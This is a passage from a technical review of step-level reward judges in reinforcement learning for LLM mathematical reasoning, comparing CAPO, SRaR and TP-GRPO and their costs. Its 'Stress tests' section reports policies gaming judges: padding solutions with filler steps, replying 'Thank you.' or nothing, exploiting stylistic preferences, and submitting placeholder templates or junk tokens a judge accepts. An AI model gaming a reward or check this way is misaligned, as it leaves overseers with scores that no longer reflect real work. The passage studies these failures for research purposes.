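The paper prints one full critique of a wrong solution, and the critique is poor. The problem asks for the v that makes (−21 − √301)/10 a root of 5x² + 21x + v. Step 3 of the solution turns a plus sign into a minus, and step 8 adds two fractions with denominators 100 and 10 as if both were 100. The judge misses both mistakes and flags steps 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11, despite an instruction in the prompt not to blame a step for an earlier mistake. Five of these steps do correct algebra on the faulty lines they inherit, and step 10 consists only of the words "Solving for v, we find:". In training, the two mistaken steps would have received 0 and the six sound steps −1.

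This one critique doesn't show how often the judge is wrong, and a vote among several might have corrected it. But voting added little for the 7-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 34.4% on mathematics with one critique per rollout and 34.8% with a majority vote over four. Flagging every step that any of the four critiques mentioned gave 35.0%, even though this rule should produce the most false alarms. So either the judge is usually right, or the policy benefits from something less precise than the location of each error.

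Flagging random steps, while keeping the number of flagged tokens in each rollout the same, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the policy improved as much as it did with the judge's flags, CAPO's success would not be due to finding the right steps.

### Better credit or help from a stronger model

CAPO's judges have 10 to 70 times as many parameters as the policies they train, and the paper compares this setup to a teacher and a student. Part of the gain could therefore come from transferring the larger model's knowledge rather than from assigning credit more precisely.

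In the team's answer-only control, a generative model judged the solution as a whole, and training combined its verdict with the answer checker's. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 31.1% in mathematics and 34.5% overall, the same as with GRPO alone. A large model's judgment is therefore not enough by itself to improve the policy.

But this control can't rule out the transfer of knowledge. The checker already determines whether the answer is right, so a second verdict on the same question adds almost no information. CAPO's judge adds much more information, because identifying the wrong steps depends on the large model's mathematical ability. A better control would give both policies the same verdicts and vary only where the credit goes. One policy would receive each verdict as credit for its own step, and the other would receive the sum of the verdicts as a single score for the whole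 solution.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. (The first author of the CAPO paper is a different Xie.) They call their method SRaR.

### Question-specific rubrics

SRaR's judge uses a checklist written for each problem. GPT-5 first attempts the problem several times, and its solutions are sorted into right and wrong using the known answer. GPT-5 then compares the two groups and writes up to eight items, each describing a step that a solution should contain, a mistake to avoid, or an especially good idea. For example, one problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Its checklist has one item for multiplying the two equations and another for the mistake of losing the 2 that appears when expanding the product.

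During training, GPT-OSS-20B reads each rollout, marks which items apply and names the step each one belongs to. The expected steps share 0.8 points, the mistakes share −1 and the good ideas share 1. SRaR adds up the points for each step and compares them across rollouts, so it compares the second step of one solution with the second steps of the others. The advantage of a token is then

outcome advantage + (points for its step − mean for that step number) ÷ standard deviation for that step number

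An invented checklist for the two mask rollouts from earlier has two expected steps, finding 6 masks a day and doubling that to 12, and two mistakes, claiming that a day has two days in it and adding 2 instead of doubling. Both first lines earn 0.4 points, so comparing them adds nothing. Rollout A's second line earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and rollout B's earns −0.5. With only two rollouts, these become +1 and −1. The final advantages are +1 and +2 for A's lines, and −1 and −2 for B's.

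The false line about two days gets the largest advantage of the four because the only alternative was worse. Adding a third rollout that doubles the figure correctly would lower the false line's advantage to +0.62 and give the correct line +1.97. Because the credit is relative, it depends on the policy writing at least some good versions of a step. It also assumes that steps in the same numbered position serve comparable purposes, which may not hold when two solutions use different methods.

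The SRaR paper compares several ways of training Qwen3 models with their long reasoning mode switched off. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO that also uses only outcome rewards. Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) uses the same checklists and judge as SRaR but combines the verdicts into one score for the whole solution. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics test sets.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
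|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| RaR, one score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR, credit per step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

DAPO is the right baseline because SRaR uses its training settings. Adding the checklists as a single score improved the smaller policy by 1.7 points and the larger one by 0.8. Assigning the same kind of verdicts to individual steps improved them by another 3.6 and 2.8 points. Both methods have access to GPT-5's knowledge, so it can't easily explain the second gain.

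The judge's size doesn't explain the gain either. When Qwen3-4B, half the size of the 8-billion-parameter policy, replaced GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, SRaR still averaged 71.0%, two points above RaR with GPT-OSS-20B. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, SRaR averaged 70.9%. Checking a solution against a detailed list is presumably much easier than finding errors without one. These results are the strongest evidence here that more precise credit helps a policy, although GPT-5 had already done the difficult work of writing the list.

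To measure the judge's accuracy, two of the authors also marked 664 checklist items from 100 training rollouts. They agreed with the judge 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied (kappa 0.76). When both they and the judge named a step for an item, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. The policy improved despite these disagreements. Such errors are less harmful if they are unrelated to one another, since training averages over many rollouts.

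### Where SRaR's gains came from

Part of SRaR's advantage over RaR comes from reducing repetitive self-correction. RaR's checklist score can reward visible effort such as rechecking, and policies trained with it often kept correcting themselves until they reached the length limit. On the 2025 AIME exam, self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 per response before training to 25.4 with RaR and 14.8 with SRaR. The team classed 48.1% of RaR's responses as repetitive loops, compared with 26.5% of SRaR's.

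Among responses without loops, the two policies were about equally accurate (53.4% for RaR and 52.8% for SRaR). SRaR did better on this exam because it looped less often and its looping responses were correct more often. Per-step credit may therefore have helped the policy finish its solutions more than it improved the reasoning in the ones it finished. The increase from 0.9 to 14.8 also makes it hard to accept the team's claim that SRaR removes the incentive to loop.

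The paper also reports that problems with more steps benefit more. The evidence is a correlation of 0.91 between the average number of steps and the gain over RaR across six test sets, using the smaller policy. The larger policy did not show this pattern. It gained most on OlympiadBench (7.4 points) and on Minerva (6.6 points), which has the shortest solutions, and less than one point on each of the other four sets, including both AIME exams. The OlympiadBench gain is about 50 more problems solved out of 674, too many to dismiss as noise. But the team sampled only one answer per problem on OlympiadBench and Minerva, compared with 32 on the AIME exams.

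A language model judged every step of the smaller policy's solutions to the 30 AIME problems. SRaR produced 14 solutions with a right answer and no wrong step, and RaR produced 10. None of SRaR's right answers relied on a wrong step, compared with two of RaR's. SRaR did better on both measures, as expected, but the numbers are too small to establish that step credit makes reasoning more reliable.

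SRaR needs the policy to label its steps with headings. Without the prompt that asks for them, the average fell to 67.9%, about the same as DAPO. When the team removed the comparison across rollouts, the average fell to 56.8%, below GRPO, because the policy learned to put everything into a single step. Mixing the checklist points into the outcome reward before normalising lowered the average by only half a point. Using only the checklist items about mistakes gave 72.0%, nearly as high as the full checklist.

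### Credit for whole thoughts

Models that reason at length make false starts, and a policy may need to make some of them before it finds the answer. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TP-GRPO, a method for such models, partly in response to DeepSeek's reasons for not using process rewards in R1.

The judge in TP-GRPO doesn't have to solve the problem. If a solution reaches the right answer, the judge looks for places where the policy flags an error in its own reasoning, often with a word such as "wait". It traces each error back to the step that caused it, then assesses the steps in between. If the answer is wrong, the judge compares the long reasoning with the short write-up that follows. It treats steps that reappear in the write-up as contributing to the wrong answer and leaves the others undecided. TP-GRPO then merges neighbouring steps with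 the same verdict into one "thought".

Let r be the ordinary GRPO advantage of the rollout and p the share of rollouts with a right answer. The advantage for each kind of thought is:

| Thought | Advantage | 4 of 8 rollouts right | 6 of 8 rollouts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound thought | r | +1 | +0.58 |
| Right answer, mistaken thought | r − p | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| Wrong answer, used in the write-up | r | −1 | −1.73 |
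| Wrong answer, not used in the write-up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a hard problem, training still reinforces a mistaken thought that the policy later repaired, though less than the rest of the solution. Once six of the eight rollouts succeed, training discourages such mistakes. The policy can therefore explore while a problem is hard and learn to avoid detours once it becomes easy. Adding extra correct steps doesn't increase the reward, because they merge into the same thought and a sound thought gets no more than it would from the outcome reward.

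The method can't find an error that the policy never corrected. If a policy wrote that there are two days in a day, got 12 and continued, the judge would have no correction to trace and would count the line as sound. TP-GRPO can make reasoning more direct, but it does little to make it more accurate. When all the rollouts fail, r is zero and so is every advantage, so TP-GRPO gets no signal from these groups, while CAPO does.

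He and colleagues compared TP-GRPO with their own GRPO training on five test sets, using policies distilled from DeepSeek R1:

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.1 | 49.6 after 850 updates | 50.1 after 140 updates |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.8 | 65.3 after 400 updates | 67.2 after 214 updates |

TP-GRPO's gain in accuracy is only half a point for the small policy and 1.9 points for the larger one. The main claim is about speed. TP-GRPO needed far fewer updates, even though it trained on solutions from an older version of the policy. Training on such solutions made plain GRPO slower and less accurate in a separate test.

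The count of updates makes the method look more efficient than it is, though, because it leaves out discarded solutions. The team discarded every solution that received no process reward, and skipped correct solutions with reasoning shorter than 4,096 characters because they seldom contain errors. The policy therefore trained on longer solutions with identifiable mistakes. This selection could itself speed up learning, but the paper doesn't test this with a GRPO run on the same selected solutions without step credit. The team also chose the reported version of the small policy partly by its scores on one of the test exams.

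Weaker judges did almost as well. Over four of the test sets, the small policy averaged 51.6% with Qwen3-32B as judge, 51.3% with Qwen3-4B and 51.1% with Gemma-3-12B. He et al. take this as evidence that the method doesn't need a strong judge. But with the Gemma judge, the policy only learned in fewer updates than with GRPO, which reached the same 51.1% average.

### What the judging costs

All three methods add a large amount of computation to training:

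| Method | Policy and judge, in billions of parameters | Judging for each rollout | Gain over outcome rewards alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | 7 and 72 | 4 critiques | 3.6 points over GRPO |
| SRaR | 8 and 20 | 1 reading against a checklist | 5.3 points over DAPO |
| TP-GRPO | 7 and 32 | several prompts | 1.9 points over GRPO |

(The gains come from different test sets and can't be compared directly.)

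CAPO samples 16 rollouts per problem, and its judge writes 64 critiques per problem in every pass through the data. Just reading a solution once takes the 72-billion-parameter judge about ten times as much arithmetic as the 7-billion-parameter policy needed to write it. SRaR needs about 205,000 judgements for a training run of 200 updates with 128 problems each, plus the checklists that GPT-5 writes for 16,000 problems. He and colleagues found judging so slow that they sample enough solutions for 50 updates and judge them all before updating the policy, which is why the policy's training data is out of date.

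None of the three main comparisons gives both methods the same total computation. Training on outcome rewards doesn't require running the judge, so the saved computation could go to more rollouts, problems or updates. The figures for TP-GRPO's small policy allow a rough estimate of that saving. By a common rule of thumb, a model does two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. Writing a solution and training on it therefore takes four times as much computation as writing it alone. A single reading by the 32-billion-parameter judge takes as much as writing about 21 solutions with the policy.

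GRPO's 850 updates used 34,000 solutions and took as much computation as writing 136,000. TP-GRPO's 140 updates used 5,600 solutions. If the judge read each one only once, the total computation would equal writing about 142,000 solutions, slightly more than GRPO's. With the three prompts that the method uses for a right solution, it would equal about 380,000. These totals leave out the judge's own writing and the discarded solutions, so the actual computation was higher. TP-GRPO therefore needed fewer updates but more computation. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the same calculation gives about 74,000, roughly half of GRPO's total, before counting what the judge writes. A small judge could make the method worthwhile even if the method doesn't improve final accuracy.

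Kazemnejad and colleagues did compare training times, and training with their step credit reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, but they estimated that credit from sampled continuations rather than with a judge. It also remains unclear whether the gains from judges last through longer training. On the same five test sets and from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, the openly released policy DeepScaleR reached 56.8% with outcome rewards alone, compared with TP-GRPO's 50.1%. DeepScaleR trained for 1,750 updates with much larger batches, and He and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that their method keeps improving at that scale.

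## Stress tests: how a fixed judge is exploited

CAPO, SRaR and TP-GRPO all keep the outcome reward and limit how much the judge can add to it. When researchers trained policies without such limits, the policies often learned to raise the judge's scores without solving the problems.

### Padding under a sum of step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a step judge adds anything to training when a program can already check the answers. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. The policy earned 5 points for a right answer, plus a judge's score between 0 and 1 for each step. The judge was trained on rollout labels that marked a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded.

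After one pass through the data, the policy's accuracy on the MATH test set had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%. A policy trained on right answers alone reached 30.6%. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the drop. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

The policy had learned to pad its solutions. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it opened with "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and later wrote steps of one word or an emoji. The judge gave those later steps low scores, such as 0.12 for "ready", but even a low score added to the total. Six steps like "Understand pattern" earn more than a right answer, and this solution earned 146 points, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

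Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping sets a threshold η and changes each step's reward to

min(score − η, 0)

A step above the threshold now earns nothing, and a step below it loses points, so extra steps can't raise the total. Differencing gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the next-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step earns only the reward for the answer. PPO credits a step with all the rewards from that point on, so the later scores cancel. This leaves the step's own score plus the reward for the answer, however many steps follow.

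Both remedies prevented the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differencing and 31.4% with both. Using the judge no longer lowered accuracy, but it added less than a percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Some simpler remedies looked unreliable. When solutions were artificially padded, a fixed penalty per step, or dividing the reward by the solution's length, could still leave the padded version ranked above the original.

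### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with step judges. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score as its credit, and every later step receives 0. In practice they use a smooth approximation, which multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

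weight of step i = exp(−score of i ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(−score ÷ T) over all steps)

T is a small constant, 0.1 in their experiments, so most of the weight falls on the lowest score.

Suppose a judge scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The policy could insert two filler steps after the first, each scoring 0.95, or write a single harmless opening sentence, also scoring 0.95, and stop.

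| Formula | Three steps | With two filler steps | Opening sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.30 | 4.20 | 0.95 |
| Clipping, threshold 0.85 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Differencing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Filler nearly doubles the sum and leaves the minimum unchanged, though PURE's smooth approximation of the minimum rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.65. But under both the minimum and clipping, the opening sentence alone scores higher than the real attempt. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 5 points for a right answer outweigh that advantage, but a policy trained on the minimum alone gets no separate points for a right answer.

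Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from their training run. The first three steps only prepare the work, and several of the later steps are wrong. The sum gives the three preparatory steps credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the first wrong step −1.07. Training on these numbers teaches the policy to write preparatory steps without ever starting the solution, and they observed this failure. Under the smooth minimum, all nine steps get negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most negative (−0.32).

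They trained a 7-billion-parameter scoring judge on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 problems. Training with the sum collapsed around update 25, even when the policies were also rewarded for right answers, while training with the minimum improved them. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics test sets. The last column is for policies that were also rewarded for right answers on a tenth of the problems.

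| Policy | Before training | Right answers only | Judge only | Judge, and some right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Training on the judge's reward alone worked about as well as rewarding only right answers, and on the MATH500 test set training with the judge reached the same accuracy with about 30% as many updates. The highest figure, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a 40-problem exam on which the policy trained with the combined reward solved nine more problems than with either reward alone. Without that exam, the three versions of the larger mathematics policy are within a point of one another. For the other two policies, the combined reward still leads by at least two points without AMC23.

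These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show how the runs ended. Every run that used only the judge eventually failed. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the judge's reward rose sharply around update 270 while the share of right answers fell. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a scoring judge processes text from left to right. When it scores "Thank you.", it can't take into account that no solution follows, and the sentence itself contains no mistake.

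Checkable rewards on about 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent this. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another run with the combined reward, training went well for only 360 updates. At update 361 the answer checker began to pass some long, highly repetitive solutions, and by update 365 accuracy had collapsed. Counting such solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The judge could have caught the repetition, but its training data contained nothing like it.

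### Training on the judge alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tries to break two open scoring judges. Skywork's judge estimates the chance of success, so the paper uses its score after the last step as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's judge looks for the first error, so the paper uses its lowest step score.

They began without any training. GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, either changing only the style or damaging the logic, and they measured how far each judge's score moved. A good judge should ignore the style edits and react strongly to the damage. These are the average changes for the 7-billion-parameter judges:

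| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, reordering, more or fewer words | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different question altogether | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both judges correctly ignored style. They responded unevenly to damage, and Qwen's judge gave almost the same scores when it could not see the question. The finer comparisons are less certain because parts of the paper conflict. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's judge reliably penalises a swapped question and that Qwen's mostly does not, but Qwen's average score dropped more. A figure caption describes Qwen's judge as missing unfounded assumptions, but they lowered its score by 0.78. A search for adversarial text found 100 tokens that raised the smallest Skywork judge's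 average score on flawed solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The same approach barely affected the larger Skywork judge and failed on Qwen's.

Next they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with the judge's score as the only reward. Under the smallest Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 (the abstract gives above 0.9), while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Under Qwen's judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

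To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the researchers had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 exam, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded solutions. Training had raised the score by 0.395 and rewording lowered it by 0.169, so 43% of the gain depended on style.

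The other 57% survived the change of wording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy hardly moved. In the earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork judge's score by just 0.02. The effect was about eight times as large on solutions that a policy had learned to write for the smaller judge. The exact ratio means little, because the judges differ in size and Tiwari and colleagues don't report the effect of rewording the untrained policy's solutions. Still, a judge that appears insensitive to style on ordinary text can have stylistic preferences that a policy will learn to exploit in training.

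The experiment is harsher than ordinary training. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few good solutions to learn from, and it had no reward for correct answers to discourage it from exploiting the judge. The paper also lacks a comparison run with an outcome reward, which might also have failed to raise accuracy on such hard problems. The rise in the judge's reward and the text that received it are therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than low accuracy alone.

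The collapse under Qwen's judge also weakens Cheng and colleagues' claim about the sum, because it happened under minimum scoring. The two methods differ, since Tiwari and colleagues gave one minimum to the whole solution, while PURE assigns different credit to the steps before and after the worst one. But PURE's runs on the judge alone ended similarly, with empty or irrelevant replies.

Both outcomes follow from how the step scores are combined. Summing positive scores pushes the policy towards more steps, while taking the minimum pushes it towards fewer, because another step can never raise the minimum and may lower it. If the judge gives a low score to one in ten substantive steps, an eight-step solution has a 57% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9^8), whereas an opening sentence with no mathematics in it is unlikely to get a low score. Neither method requires the policy to answer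 the question, which is why even a small share of checkable rewards made such a difference. But checkable rewards also fail if the step scores can outgrow them, as happened when Gao and colleagues' policy reached 146 points.

### Judges that accept too much

A better formula can't help much with a false step that the judge scores highly. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme case from a search through partial solutions, where a scoring judge gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

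*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this leniency partly to the training labels. Most step labels in PRM800K are positive, because even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake. The usual loss function treats each label separately, and a judge that has seen mostly correct steps tends to approve a plausible step when the evidence is unclear. Agrawal and colleagues compared several judges on PRMBench, including PRISM, which they trained to reduce the bias. ThinkPRM, GenPRM and GPT-4o are generative judges, and the others are scoring judges.

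| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, 7 billion parameters | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM, 7 billion | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| PRISM, 7 billion | 87.3% | 47.1% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Their proof concerns a judge that picks one solution from many. If a share p of solutions is right, and the judge accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, then its success rate can never exceed

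p ÷ (p + (1 − p)α)

however many solutions it can choose from. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.5 the limit is one in three. A judge that accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some right ones has no such limit. It only needs more solutions to choose from.

That asymmetry holds only for a judge that never accepts a wrong solution, and every judge in the table accepts many wrong steps. Suppose the judge with α = 0.5 also rejects half of the right solutions. The limit is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, the same as picking at random. The limit depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, which the last column of the table gives for steps. By that ratio, GenPRM is no worse than GPT-4o, even though it rejects almost half of all correct steps.

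PRISM learns from pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same text. Training widens the gap between their scores instead of fitting each label separately. About 26,000 such pairs came from PRM800K. Agrawal and colleagues also used later steps of the same solution as wrong continuations, since a line that is true at step 7 may be unjustified at step 3. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Starting from Qwen's judge, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

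The benefit for training a policy is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO under each judge. The policy trained with PRISM scored higher on grade-school problems (42.5% against 31.2%), AMC (9.6% against 3.6%) and MATH500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly lower on Minerva and OlympiadBench. Both policies scored zero on AIME. The paper doesn't compare either policy with the untrained one or with one trained on an outcome reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, an older model of the same size started at 24.9% on the MATH test set, so both judges may have made the policy worse, with PRISM doing less damage.

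### Stronger judges and rubrics

The clearest evidence on whether a stronger judge resists exploitation comes from generative judges that either compare a final answer with a reference or check a response against a question-specific rubric. None of them judges reasoning steps.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to the same responses but had no influence on training. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected.

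| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

A judge that agrees more with the panel will, almost by definition, have less of its credit rejected, so the trend during training is more informative than the amount rejected. The share of undeserved credit grew as the policy learned under the weak judge, but not under the strong one. Similarly, on a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving until training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited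 the weak judge in the same way. Each setting had only one training run.

The strong judge made fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds, so a stronger judge reduces the opportunities for exploitation without eliminating them. In about a third of the mistakes, a judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In another third, it credited something the response only implied. In most of the rest, it gave credit for a related idea, or just the right topic, when the response didn't make the specific claim.

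They also can't repair a rubric that leaves something out. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred its response to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Padding exploits a sum of step scores in the same way, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

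Changes to the training algorithm can sometimes make up for a weak judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy learned to fool a small answer judge with stray brackets and HTML tags. With a penalty on steep changes in the reward, training with a weaker judge matched training with a stronger judge without the penalty. A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, also reduced the hacking. Such a penalty did not help in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where policies exploited a 14-billion-parameter judge at every penalty strength tested. Gao and colleagues also used a KL penalty, but their policy still padded its solutions.

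### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which one a policy would exploit first. Their judges compare a final answer with a reference, and some of them accept junk such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind and calculated each one's exposure:

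exposure = responses per update × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

The runs used 256 responses per update. If the policy writes one pattern in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.3, or about 3.1 rewarded responses per update. If another pattern appears in 0.3% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is only about 0.7. The judge is three times as likely to wrongly accept the rarer pattern, but the policy should exploit the common one first because that pattern is rewarded more often.

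Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 main runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of those runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In six further runs, they chose pairs of patterns that exposure ranked differently from one of the simpler measures, and the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure every time. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict exploitation. One checker that its developers had tuned for the task was more accurate than its parent model but fared worse.

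Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most rollouts in a GRPO group fail, junk that the judge accepts stands out and receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. This is a concern when using step judges, which are supposed to be most useful where right answers are rare.

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another after a delay of only 10 or 20 updates. Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

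The main weakness of the study is that the policy had to be trained to produce the junk patterns. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original model contained any of them, and without fine-tuning on them the policy exploited none in 300 updates. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to its fine-tuning data. About a quarter of the examples contained them in the main runs, and 3–4% did in the six later runs. A larger policy might also find patterns that nobody has listed.

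Padding would need no such help with step judges. Policies already restate problems and announce plans, and most judges approve such steps because they are true. If a fifth of responses opened with a needless line and the judge approved every one, the exposure would be about 51 per update, far above any in these runs. Lyu and colleagues did not test step judges, but the calculation is consistent with how quickly Cheng and colleagues' policy collapsed under the sum, in about 25 updates.

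### Scoring and generative judges compared

Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative judges would resist exploitation better, because a model that writes an analysis could notice endless repetition or a reply with no solution in it. The idea is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, nor do those of Gao and colleagues or Tiwari and colleagues, because all three groups trained policies against scoring judges.

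The best support comes from PRMBench, where generative judges accepted fewer wrong steps than ordinary scoring judges. But nobody had trained a policy to fool any of these judges, and Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test shows how much the results can change. PRISM, a scoring judge with better training data, matched or beat the generative judge ThinkPRM on both correct and wrong steps, so some of the generative judges' advantage may come from their training rather than from the analysis they write.

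In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with answer judges, policies exploited several generative judges but never xVerify, a half-billion-parameter checker that returns a verdict without an analysis. It accepted each junk pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. This shows that a judge can resist these attacks without writing an analysis. It doesn't show that scoring judges are safer, because checking an answer against a reference is a much narrower task than judging a step.

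A judge's writing can also create a weakness. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a policy proposed research ideas, and a generative judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to submit a template with placeholders where the idea should be. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs and then climbed to nearly 1. CAPO's judge also receives a reference solution, so in principle it could fill in a vague step the same way.

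The generative step judges in CAPO, SRaR and TP-GRPO did not cause a collapse in their main runs, but each policy also received an outcome reward. CAPO's policy still drifted towards easy steps when the penalty for errors was too high. Whether a generative judge would detect an empty reply depends partly on how much of the solution it is given. CAPO's judge is given the complete solution, so it could flag that the reply never answers the question. StepWiser's judge is given only the text up to the current step, so it would accept a harmless opening sentence as readily as a scoring judge would.

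Generative judges have been tested less than scoring judges, and no experiment has shown that they resist exploitation better. In StepWiser, Xiong and colleagues trained a judge of each kind from the same model on the same labels, so the two could be compared fairly. Training one policy against each judge, with no outcome reward and the same formula for combining step scores, would show whether the generative judge's written analysis delays exploitation or only changes its form.

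## Experiments in which the judge is itself trained

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit them over hundreds of updates. Training the judge might remove those mistakes or introduce new ones. Developers tune the judge and then freeze it, update a separate judge while the policy trains, or train one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. In all three, the main question is what the judge is rewarded for, because the policy can exploit any mistakes that this reward doesn't penalize.

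### A judge tuned first and then frozen

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied judges that compare a final answer with a known one. These judges don't check individual steps, but the experiment shows how tuning can change a judge that is then used to train a policy. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the judge saw only the answers that the program rejected. The judge was meant to accept correct answers in an unusual form, such as 45° when the known answer is π/4. A solution with a wrong answer earned the full reward if the judge accepted it.

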